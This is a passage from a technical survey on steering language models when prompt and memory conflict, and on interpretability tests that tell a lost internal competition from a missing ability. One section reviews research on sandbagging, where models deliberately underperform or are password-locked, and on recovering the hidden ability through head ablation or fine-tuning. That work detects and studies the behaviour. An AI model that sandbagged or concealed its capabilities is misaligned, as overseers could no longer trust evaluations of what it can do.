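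PASTA chooses the heads by steering each one separately on several tasks, ranking them by performance on each task, and keeping those that rank highly on all of them. A user can also try to emphasize text without changing the model. *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024) describes *marked prompting*, which puts symbols such as asterisks around the important text.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) removes attention heads. Its method, PH3, uses path patching to find *memory heads*, which support the memorized answer, and *context heads*, which support the answer in the prompt. For a prompt that names Rome as the capital of France, PH3 runs a corrupted version with "Rome" replaced by a placeholder. It then reruns the original prompt with one head's output taken from the corrupted run and every other head held fixed. If Rome's lead over Paris shrinks, that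 head was supporting the prompt's answer. PH3 sets the strongest context heads to zero to make the model rely on memory, or removes memory heads to make it rely on the prompt.

Averaged over eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, zeroing context heads raised the share of memorized answers to questions about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%. Zeroing memory heads raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Jin and colleagues used only questions that the models could answer without the false statement in the prompt. A different answer after zeroing heads is therefore good evidence, as with the contradictory biographies, that the mechanism behind that answer had lost a competition.

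Telling a model to rely on memory sometimes made it give the memorized answer less often. In GPT-2 XL, this instruction lowered the share of memorized answers from 59.2% to 12.5%. GPT-2 XL was not trained to follow instructions, so the result is a poor guide to how chat models would respond.

The heads that Jin and colleagues found using prompts about capitals also worked on other relations, but less reliably. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memorized answers rose from 42% to 74% for official languages, but only from 42% to 53% for continents. In LLaMA2-7B, the share for continents rose much more, from 31% to 91%.

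### Heads that change roles

PH3 assumes that a head plays the same role in every prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that heads often change roles. They used two kinds of false context, a single sentence and a coherent paragraph elaborating on the same claim. Using single sentences about capitals, they picked the four heads in Gemma-2b that most suppressed the false answer. Zeroing one of these, head 3 in layer 9, raised the false answer's probability by 0.13 with single sentences but lowered it by 0.17 with paragraphs, so the head had switched from supporting memory to supporting the context. One of the other three switched in the same way.

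Li and colleagues explain this with a small theoretical model in which one head both copies from the prompt and recalls facts. Its contributions to the two answers are proportional to

copied answer: e^(s₁) × w₁  recalled answer: e^(s₂) × w₂

where *s* is the head's attention score for the word it reads and *w* is how strongly it promotes the corresponding answer. If s₁ = 2, w₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 and w₂ = 2, copying contributes 7.4 and recall 5.4. If another prompt lowers s₁ to 1, copying falls to 2.7 and the same head favours the recalled answer. Multiplying the head's output by a positive factor scales both contributions equally, so it can't change which answer the head favours.

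Another problem is that the effects of changing individual heads don't simply add up, because later heads use the output of earlier ones. With paragraph conflicts, the right capital had an average probability of 0.03. Zeroing the head that helped most raised it to 0.12, and zeroing the best three raised it to 0.24. Zeroing the best ten raised it to only 0.14, although zeroing each of them alone had helped.

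### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("just run twice") to avoid both problems. To choose heads, it scales the output of one head at a time by positive and negative factors on a small set of prompts. It measures how the desired answer's probability changes, separately for prompts with no false context, with a false sentence and with a false paragraph. JuICE discards any head that makes the result worse on average in any of these conditions, then keeps the best five or ten, depending on the model's size. It makes separate lists of heads to strengthen and heads to weaken.

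JuICE then answers each new prompt in two runs:

1. It runs the model normally and saves the chosen heads' outputs.
2. It runs the model again and adds a multiple of each saved output to that head's new output. The multiple is positive for heads on the first list and negative for heads on the second.

The saved outputs matter because weakening one head can change what a later head does. Suppose a late head copies "London" because an earlier head directs its attention to that word. Once the method has weakened the earlier head, the late head recalls "Warsaw" instead.

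| Late head's contribution | London | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| First run, saved | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Second run, after weakening the earlier head | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| If the method zeroes the head in a single run | 0 | 0 |
| If JuICE subtracts the saved output | −2.8 | 2.0 |

Zeroing the late head would remove the recall that weakening the earlier head made possible. JuICE removes the copying found in the first run and keeps most of the recall. It also gives "London" a negative contribution, which the head did not produce in either run.

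Li and colleagues tested six models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters on eleven datasets. Six of the datasets test recall of facts that the prompt may contradict, and five require the model to follow the prompt instead of its memory. The table gives average accuracy on the six fact datasets when the prompt contained a false paragraph. "Instruction" means telling the model to ignore the paragraph.

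| Model | Unmodified | Instruction | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 0.2% | 10.5% | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.2% | 19.8% | 54.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.4% | 3.7% | 39.2% | 84.7% |
| Olmo-7b | 1.8% | 25.4% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| Phi2-2.7b | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% |
| StableLm2-1.6b | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.2% | 63.5% |

The heads were selected using only prompts about capitals, but they also worked for athletes' sports, book authors and company founders, so a general push towards capitals can't explain their effect. JuICE's advantage over PH3 was much smaller on false sentences, where the two were nearly equal in Llama2-7B and PH3 was slightly ahead in Olmo-7b. A version of JuICE with only one run reached 52.7% on false paragraphs in Gemma-2b, 21 points below the full method, so the second run accounts for a substantial part of the result.

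Transfer was weaker when the goal was to make models follow the prompt. Li and colleagues chose heads for this on a dataset of proverb endings, and that dataset supplied much of the average gain. In StableLm2-1.6b, JuICE raised accuracy from 32% to 64% on proverb endings but only from 10% to 13% on NQ-Swap, where CAD reached 37%. CAD also did better than JuICE on NQ-Swap in Olmo-7b and Phi2-2.7b. JuICE had the highest average over the five datasets in every model, but without proverb endings, CAD would have a higher average than JuICE in Phi2-2.7b and StableLm2-1.6b.

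### Cost, access and side effects

None of these methods updates the model's weights, but they need different kinds of access:

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Choose *a* | Score each token a second time | Scores over the vocabulary |
| PASTA | Test each head on several tasks | Rescale attention in some heads | Attention weights |
| PH3 | Patch each head | None | Heads' outputs |
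| JuICE | Test each head, then tune the factors | A second run | Heads' outputs |

CAD adds proportionally less computation as the document gets longer. According to *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), the model processes the document once and the question and answer twice. For a 1,000-token document, a 20-token question and a 10-token answer, CAD processes 1,060 tokens instead of 1,030, an increase of 3%. If the document has only 20 tokens, the increase is 60%.

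CAD needs the model's scores but not its weights. Many commercial services don't provide these scores, so Tao and Agrawal could test two GPT-5 models only with ordinary prompting. The other methods need to read or change activations, which an outside user can do only with an open model.

Preparation can take longer than the table suggests. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports about two hours for PASTA's original search, compared with one or two minutes for a newer way of choosing heads. JuICE selected its heads from four examples but also needed validation data to tune the factors. It worked fairly well on new wording, with Llama3-8B averaging 70.7% on paraphrased prompts with false paragraphs, about 14 points below its result on the original wording.

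Removing heads can damage recall even when the prompt contains nothing false. In Li and colleagues' tests, PH3 lowered Gemma-2b's average accuracy on such prompts from 78.1% to 61.2%, and its accuracy on book authors from 73.0% to 33.3%. JuICE left the average almost unchanged at 79.1%. These results don't show how either method affects abilities such as writing code or holding a long conversation. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they remove may have other functions and that they haven't explored how removing them affects the model's other abilities.

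Neither Tao and Agrawal nor Li and colleagues compared their methods with fine-tuning the same model to use its context properly. The nearest comparison is in Shi and colleagues' results for FLAN-T5, whose training included questions with supporting documents. Its 3-billion-parameter version scored 71.4% on NQ-Swap with ordinary decoding, nearly twice LLaMA-30B's score with CAD. CAD added only 1.9 points to FLAN-T5's score and lowered its accuracy on the original questions from 81.8% to 80.3%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways and FLAN-T5 had trained on the original version of this dataset. Still, training may achieve more than changing the decoding method when the desired behaviour is known in advance.

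Comparisons with prompting also depend heavily on the prompt. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question about a capital had a larger effect than most of these methods do. A weak instruction is therefore an easy baseline to beat, particularly in base models that haven't learned to follow instructions.

### Choosing which source to trust

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which answer they wanted. On NQ-Swap, the right answer is the one in the altered document, and on the fact datasets it is the one the model memorized. An ordinary prompt doesn't indicate which source is right. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorized Argentina as the men's football world champions, which stopped being true after the 2026 final. A sentence in the prompt naming Spain should override this memory. But someone could insert a false sentence naming Brazil, and CAD would strengthen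 its influence in the same way.

Suppose that the prompt is right in a fraction *p* of the conflicts a model encounters, that memory is right in the rest, and that the model follows the prompt in a fraction *f* of conflicts whether or not the prompt is right. Its accuracy on these conflicts is

p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

More effective steering does more harm when the chosen direction is wrong. Increasing *f* from 0.60 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 58% to 86% if the prompt is right nine times out of ten, but lowers it from 46% to 32% if the prompt is right only three times out of ten.

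Removing context heads is also a crude defence against false statements in the prompt, because the same heads may carry true ones. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false sentence about a capital, its answer matched the true one 97.6% of the time. The model seemed to copy the answer from the prompt instead of recalling it, so removing the copying heads might have made the right answer less likely.

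Methods that adjust to each input don't solve this problem, because they measure how much a document changes the prediction, not whether the document is true. Under NWCAD's rules, the model keeps a confident memorized answer if the document has little effect on the prediction, but usually follows the document if the prediction changes sharply. A clear, confident falsehood could easily cause such a change. Raising the threshold for disagreement protects more memorized answers but also blocks more corrections. In a version with only the first rule, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 increased accuracy with misleading documents from 88% to 94% but reduced it with helpful ones from 83% to 45%.

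A better method would need evidence about the source itself, such as who wrote a document, when they wrote it, and whether independent documents agree with it. Some of that evidence may be available only to the software that retrieved the document. That software could pass it to the model through source labels like those proposed for conflicting instructions.

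## Telling a lost competition from a missing ability

Amplifying some heads or suppressing a group of neurons can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but this doesn't by itself explain the original error. The right mechanism may have been active and outweighed, or the intervention may have added a bias that happens to suit the test questions. Six tests help to separate these possibilities:

| Test | What a positive result rules out |
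|---|---|
| On the failing input, some component raises the right answer above close alternatives | Nothing that reaches the output favours the answer |
| The same component does so on new inputs with other right answers | A lucky match, or a component that always promotes one token |
| Weakening the rival, without touching the right answer's mechanism, restores the right answer | The intervention supplied the answer |
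| The right answer's lead grows steadily with the size of the change | An accident of one extreme setting |
| Equally large changes to random or irrelevant components have no such effect | Any disturbance would have worked |
| Accuracy also rises where the right answer is of another type | The change only created a preference for one type of answer |

A failure that passes all six tests is very probably a lost competition. Negative results are harder to interpret. For example, if no component promotes the right answer, a gate may have switched the mechanism off, so researchers need to look for a gate before concluding that the ability is missing.

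### Promotion on the failing input

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads. If each ranked four candidate answers at random, about 300 would rank the right one highest on any given prompt. Finding such a head in a failing run is therefore weak evidence of the ability until researchers have tested the same head on other prompts. If the right answers vary across those prompts, luck soon becomes an unlikely explanation for repeated success. A head ranking answers at random would be right on at least 14 of 20 prompts only about three times in 100,000.

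Adding more prompts doesn't help if they all have the same correct answer. For each number of closing parentheses, Rai and colleagues list the heads that pass a 70% accuracy threshold. GPT-2 XL never closes four parentheses correctly, yet 14 of its heads pass on four and on no other number. A head that always promotes "))))" would get the same result.

The list also makes one of the method's successes harder to interpret. Scaling up heads raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on four parentheses to nearly 100%, but neither of that model's two sound heads reaches 70% on this length. The only head that reaches 70% fails on every other length. The improvement may have come from many small margins, or from a head biased towards "))))", rather than from a sound head that the others had outweighed.

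### Information that the model doesn't use

Researchers often look for the right answer with a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, demonstrated this with BERT, an early language model that learned by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, erased the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT's word predictions, which were 94% accurate before any change, had become worse:

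| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasing | Word prediction after erasing | After erasing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could usually detect where a phrase started, but erasing that information did no harm. The last row shows why the method needs a random control. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage.

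In these experiments, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while the random control lowered it to 57.5%, so BERT may use phrase starts a little. It may also have used them in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) restates amnesic probing as four checks and proposes more precise ways to erase information. The model must contain the target information, removing it must hurt performance, removing random information must hurt less, and adding the target information back must bring performance close to its original level.

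These checks need adapting for errors. The model is already wrong on a failing input, so erasing information about the right answer can't lower its accuracy, but it should lower the right answer's score if the model was using that information. Researchers can also patch the information in to test whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

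### Weakening the rival

Removing a competing mechanism's contribution can't supply a missing fact, so an improvement after removal is usually better evidence of an ability than an improvement after strengthening the components behind the right answer. It can still mislead when there are few possible answers. Suppose a model can't compare two numbers and a bias makes it choose the wrong one every time. Removing the bias would leave it guessing and raise its accuracy from 0% to about 50%, so an improvement suggests an ability only if it brings accuracy clearly above chance.

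Models that underperform on request are useful for checking this test, because researchers know that the ability exists. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. One set of prompts asked for correct answers, and another gave the model an incentive to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, by answering incorrectly. The researchers grouped attention heads whose outputs varied together, found the heads that lost the most connections within their group during sandbagging, and set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt.

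For comparison, they zeroed three kinds of random sets: heads from anywhere in the model, heads from the same layers as the selected ones, and heads with equally many connections. Zeroing the selected heads restored more accuracy than the average for each kind of random set, in all four models and with all four ways of grouping heads. When the prompt asked for correct answers, zeroing the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points. These controls are better than those in most of the studies described so far, although beating the average of twenty random sets is weaker evidence than beating all twenty.

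The amount recovered varied widely. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, Llama-3.3-70B scored 20% while sandbagging with five worked examples in the prompt. Zeroing the selected heads raised this to 47%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The same combination raised Mistral-24B only from 16% to 19%, which could just mean a weaker tendency to choose wrong answers. Niyigaba and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between the head groups and sandbagging.

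Accuracy far below chance can be evidence that a model has the ability. Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% on ARC-Challenge, another multiple-choice test, when it was sandbagging. A model that didn't know the answers would be very unlikely to score that low unless many of its replies were unreadable.

The effect should also grow with the size of the intervention. Accuracy can jump as soon as the right answer's logit overtakes the wrong answer's, so the difference between the two logits is a better measure. If a head adds 2.0 to that difference, increasing its output by 10% should add about 0.2 more, provided that later components don't react. Steering with the unfamiliar-name feature in Gemma 2 2B didn't have such a steady effect, since the model alternated between refusing and answering as the steering strength increased.

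Finally, the right answers must vary in type, which they didn't when Transluce suppressed neurons linked to Bible verses.

### Labels that do part of the work

Choosing which heads to scale is a small amount of training. Rai and colleagues ranked heads with 1,400 labelled prompts and chose the scaling factor with another 600. There are about 10²⁴ ways to choose ten of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, but only 256 possible rules for closing parentheses, each assigning one of four tokens to each of four lengths. The choice of heads could therefore in principle encode the whole rule, even though no weights change.

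This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the method ranks heads by how well their own outputs match the labels and doesn't try every set of heads. But using the labels to select heads could still combine ones that merely respond differently to different lengths into a rule the model didn't have before.

A control would be to run the same search for a wrong rule, such as always closing one parenthesis too few. If the search found heads that produced this rule just as easily, its success with the right rule would be little evidence of what the model had already learned. Probes have a similar weakness. Elazar and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang (2019), who found that probes can learn labels that are just noise.

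Choosing which heads to remove with labels from another task also reduces the risk that the labels themselves explain the improvement. Researchers used only a toy task to choose five GPT-J heads that copy false labels. Removing those heads also helped on other datasets, whose labels can't explain the improvement because they weren't used to choose the heads.

### Rewording, sampling and fine-tuning

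Other tests need only the model's answers. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model *exhibits* an ability if it performs well on representative inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count. If the test is to translate single French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, it's hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every prompt.

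If rewording the question produces the right answer, the model has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, though the models presumably had the knowledge to answer well. But a successful rewording doesn't show that the right mechanism was active on the original prompt, because the new wording may have activated it.

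Sampling the same prompt repeatedly can reveal a right answer that usually loses. If only two answers are plausible and the right one's logit is 3 points lower, its probability is about 5%, and it will almost certainly appear at least once in 100 samples. But a model that is guessing will also be right eventually. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked for Kalai's birthday three times, gave three different wrong dates. A model that guessed at random among 365 dates would have a 94% chance of giving the right one at least once in 1,000 samples. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires comparing how often the right answer appears with how often similar wrong answers do, over many questions.

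Fine-tuning on a few right answers is the hardest of these tests to interpret, because it can teach an ability as well as reveal one. Greenblatt and colleagues studied it with *password-locked* models, which they trained to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, one model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the strong answers without the password.

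On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password. A model can't learn to program from one example, so recovery this fast and general is a good sign that fine-tuning released an existing ability. In two of the four main tasks, even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised accuracy, perhaps by disrupting the lock.

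Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, was less reliable. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because the locked model then rarely produced a right answer to reward.

If fine-tuning fails to recover an ability, that is poor evidence that the model lacks it. Niyigaba and colleagues tried to recover hidden abilities in a password-locked version of a Mistral base model. Fine-tuning all the weights on a small number of correct answers gave 28% accuracy, while putting five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, gave 58%.

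Password-locked models may also make recovery look too easy. In a toy task, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had acquired it through fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own reasoning or goals that emerged in training. Reversing an ordinary lost competition might take hundreds of examples, and by then a model without the ability might have learned it. Fine-tuning a similar model known to lack the ability on the same examples would show how much a model can learn from them.

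### When the ability is missing

Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to *poor models*, which are models whose design can't represent the right rule or models that could represent it but haven't fitted it well. Only the first kind is certain to lack the ability, because a badly fitted model may still contain a sound mechanism with too little weight.

Their example of an unsuitable design is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model must give "her" the same probability, *p*, after each of them. The probability of "his" is at most 1 − *p*, so average accuracy over the two sentences is at most

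[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 1/2

Rebalancing can't improve on this, because the information that distinguishes the sentences never reaches the prediction. The same reasoning gives a test for larger models. If one fixed intervention corrects two inputs that need different answers, the model must already distinguish them somewhere. No fixed intervention can correct both if the activations it changes, and all other inputs to later components, are identical in the two cases.

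Whether an ability is missing can also depend on how much the model is allowed to write. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Kalai and colleagues consider this a poor-model error because DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably. Models receive the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so counting the letters requires information about how each token is spelled. V3 may lack a mechanism for counting letters in an immediate answer but still be able to count them by first spelling out the word.

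When a model gets a rarely mentioned fact wrong, the default explanation should be that it doesn't know the fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Weak, noisy and undirected mechanisms

Some failures fall between a lost competition and a missing ability. A *weak mechanism* favours the right answer on average, but not by enough to be reliable. In other cases, many noisy components push towards wrong answers for unrelated reasons. A model can also contain two mechanisms that each work well, but lack a signal for choosing between them.

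Changing the strength of the mechanism that favors the right answer can help distinguish noise from a consistent rival. Suppose this mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 0.5 points. If a rival always subtracts 0.8 points, the model is always wrong, and doubling the mechanism's output makes it always right (1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2). If there is instead normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the model is right 69% of the time, and doubling the output raises this to 84%.

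This works only if the prompts vary enough for the noise to vary. In GPT-2 XL's parentheses task, the prompts for each length were so alike that unrelated errors could have added almost the same amount every time. The model's jump from 0% to nearly 100% may therefore not mean that a consistent competing mechanism was overcome, even though it looks that way.

If the model has no signal for choosing between two mechanisms, strengthening either one corrects some answers and spoils others. For example, a model trained on two contradictory biographies can give the answer from either one but has no way to choose between them.

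The table applies the tests to cases from earlier sections, judging each answer by what the task required:

| Case | Main evidence | Main uncertainty | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J follows false labels | Zeroing five heads chosen on another task helps, and zeroing random heads barely does | Most of the accuracy gap remains | Lost competition, in part |
| Llama-2 suppresses an answer that wasn't forbidden | Restoring a few components' normal contributions brings it back | How often this happens | Lost competition |
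| Vision-language models accept a false statement about a named building | Blocking attention to the statement favours the memorized answer | Which answer the user wants | Competition through gating |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku invents a paper by Karpathy | Turning down known-answer features makes it decline | The intervention was strong | Probably a lost competition through gating |
| GPT-2 small repeats "Google" | Lowering the copied word's score raises true answers | Many true answers also appear in the product's name | Competition, often between two words in the prompt |
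| Llama-3.1-8B ignores the system prompt | One vector works even after the two instructions swap places | It may favour whichever instruction comes first | Possibly a lost competition |
| Models learn two contradictory biographies | Zeroing the heads behind one answer often produces the other | Nothing shows which is right | No signal for choosing |
| GPT-2 XL leaves parentheses open | Scaling up the same heads corrects different lengths | Prompts vary little | Ability present, opposed by noise or a rival |
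| Llama3-8B makes arithmetic errors | Its rules support the right answer slightly less when it errs | Support for the wrong answer | Probably a weak mechanism |
| Llama-3.1-8B ranks 9.11 above 9.8 | Suppressing Bible-verse neurons raises accuracy | Every right answer is the shorter number | Undecided |
| Models return the wrong value from a long list | Wrong values usually belong to the right key | No internal tests | Undecided |
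| GPT-2 XL fails at addition | Scaling up thirty heads leaves it at 0% | A gate or a poor choice of heads | Possibly a missing ability |
| Small models give the common answer to rare prompts early in training | Heads that read the distinguishing token are scarce when the error peaks | Other components might read it | Probably a missing ability, later acquired |

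## Whether comparing right and wrong runs creates two-mechanism explanations

Most of the evidence for lost competitions comes from comparing an input that a model gets right with one that it gets wrong, then dividing the logit difference between two chosen answers among the model's components. The researcher has therefore chosen two sides before measuring anything. Components that contribute positively to the right answer's logit minus the rival's are classed as supporting the right answer, and those that contribute negatively are classed as opposing it. The same division would appear in a model with one mechanism or none, so it isn't evidence that there are two.

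### Forty components without a mechanism

Suppose that forty components each add a random amount to the logit difference, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. None of them responds to anything in the prompt. On average, they divide like this:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 20 | 20 |
| Total contribution | +8.0 | −8.0 |
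| Largest single contribution | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Five largest contributions together | +4.0 | −4.0 |

In any one draw the two totals rarely cancel, and the winning answer leads by about 2.5 points on average. If the right answer is behind by that much, removing the five components that push hardest against it adds about 4 points and puts it ahead. A paper on this model could truthfully report that an eighth of the components supply half of the total push against the right answer, and that ablating them corrects the error.

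Testing the same five components on new prompts exposes the mistake if their contributions vary randomly from prompt to prompt, because they will average to zero. It doesn't help if the contributions are fixed. A head that always scores "Google" slightly above "Apple" will appear to work against "Apple" on every iPhone prompt, and averaging over a thousand such prompts will only make the result look more reliable.

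Something like this may have happened in the search for the cause of the 9.11 error. Sandoval picked the eight neurons whose activity rose most in the failing format and named them the "Hijacker Circuit". A search for the eight largest differences returns eight neurons whatever caused the error. When he later tried to steer these neurons towards their values in the working format, only one had a meaningful difference to correct, and steering never fixed the answer. Sandoval concludes that the neurons are too entangled with correct processing to separate, but we would expect the same result if they had little to do with the error.

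He also found that format tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in the failing format and 59.4% in the working one. Varying that share between 40% and 60% had no effect on the answer. The paper has too many inconsistencies for its figures to be strong evidence, but the problem is general. Two prompts in different formats produce different activity in many parts of a model, and most of those differences may be irrelevant to the error.

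### Answers outside the chosen pair

A logit difference between two answers doesn't measure a third, and filtering the data can remove third answers before the experiment starts. Dotsinski and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model predicted either the true word or the copied one. The two answers therefore covered 100% of cases before any intervention, and third answers could appear only after the researchers amplified the suppressing heads.

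The filter removed much more from a second dataset, MQuAKE. GPT-2 small could recall about 500 of the dataset's facts when nothing contradicted them, but only 228 prompts remained after the researchers added false statements and discarded cases where the model gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Recall and copying, as the experiment defines them, thus account for fewer than half of the model's predictions on facts it knew. Some of the discarded predictions may have been words such as "the", which could still lead to one of the two answers. Letting the model write a few more words and counting all the outcomes would show how often this happens.

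### Compensation after ablation

Ablation can also mislead, because changing one part of a model can change what the other parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred token with how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The score should fall by at least the direct contribution, since the replacement also deprives later layers of their usual input, but for most prompts and layers it fell by less.

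Two reactions in later layers explain the gap. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of whichever token is ahead, also lowered it less once the layer promoting that token was ablated. Around the middle of the network, where these reactions were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method of switching off random units during training that researchers had suspected of causing them.

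With invented numbers, suppose that an attention layer adds 4.0 to the right answer's score and a late MLP subtracts 1.5. After someone ablates the attention layer, the MLP subtracts nothing, and a backup layer that had been contributing nothing adds 1.3. The score falls by

4.0 − 1.5 − 1.3 = 1.2

so the ablation reveals less than a third of what the layer supplied.

The late MLP lowers the score of whichever answer is ahead, without favouring any rival. On a run that the model gets right, it therefore makes a large negative contribution to the right answer, and attribution will list it as a competing mechanism.

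The other difficulty concerns what happens after a researcher removes a supposed rival. If the right answer then wins, its support may come from a backup that became active only because of the ablation. In that case, nothing had lost a competition on the original run. One check is to ablate the rival while holding all later components at their original values. If the right answer still comes out ahead, its support was already there. (This check would miss a mechanism that the rival had been gating, since such a mechanism can recover only if later components are free to respond.)

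Backups are also one reason patching in the two directions can give different results. If two components can each produce the answer alone, a researcher who only restored components would report two strong mechanisms, and one who only broke them one at a time would report none.

### Patches that open an unused route

Patching a whole component copies everything it carries. To isolate one variable, researchers sometimes patch a single direction in the component's activations, often one an optimizer found by searching for a large effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output through a route the model doesn't use.

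Their simplest example is a network that outputs the number it receives. It has three hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Value for input *x* | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | *x* | 0 |
| B | always 0 | 2 |
| C | *x* | 1 |

Only C carries the number to the output. Now take a run with input 1 and patch it from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines A and B equally. The sum of A and B is 5 in one run and 1 in the other, and the patch divides the difference of 4 equally between the two units. A becomes 3, B becomes 2 and C stays at 1, so the output is

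0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, although the patch did not change the unit that carries the input. The patch used the difference in A, which has no effect on the output, to switch on B, which is otherwise always off.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on sentences about John and Mary. They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the two names and found one in the MLP at layer 8. Patching it removed 46.7% of the right name's lead, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, increased the lead by 8%. They then separated out the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix discards. If the direction carried the order of the names, patching the rest should have had nearly the same effect as patching the full direction, but it removed only 13.5% of the lead.

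This MLP has many such directions because it compresses 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on anything later. The patch also pushed the MLP's output into a range that it doesn't normally reach on these sentences, which is itself a warning sign. A direction in the residual stream did much better on the same checks. Patching it reversed the right name's lead on average, and still did so after the researchers removed the part that could not affect later components.

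The finding also matters for editing facts in a model. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to making a small edit to a layer's weights. An edit can therefore change the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, even if that layer never stored the fact.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wu and colleagues (2024) defended the search method, partly by arguing that a direction found this way is useful because it still predicts and controls what the model does. That is a fair answer if the aim is to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone claiming that a mechanism lost a competition, because a route that was off during the failing run wasn't competing. Makelov and colleagues add that the distinction between used and unused routes is artificial in their three-unit network,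 where a different choice of axes would make the unused route look like the real one. They argue that this objection doesn't apply to GPT-2, because the new axes would have to mix activations from separate components.

### Several valid explanations of one behaviour

Even without any of these faults, more than one explanation may pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every subnetwork. On their own, 85 subnetworks computed XOR perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

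Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on up to four functions at once reduced the number. A language model uses each component for many tasks, so it might have fewer possible explanations than its size suggests, but nobody can enumerate its subnetworks to check.

Researchers can still search for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for subnetworks of GPT-2 that choose the right name in the John and Mary sentences with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two subnetworks have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, about twice as many as two random sets of these sizes would share, yet both choose the right name every time. In another case three connections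 were enough, but none was indispensable, because the search still found good alternatives when any one of them was excluded.

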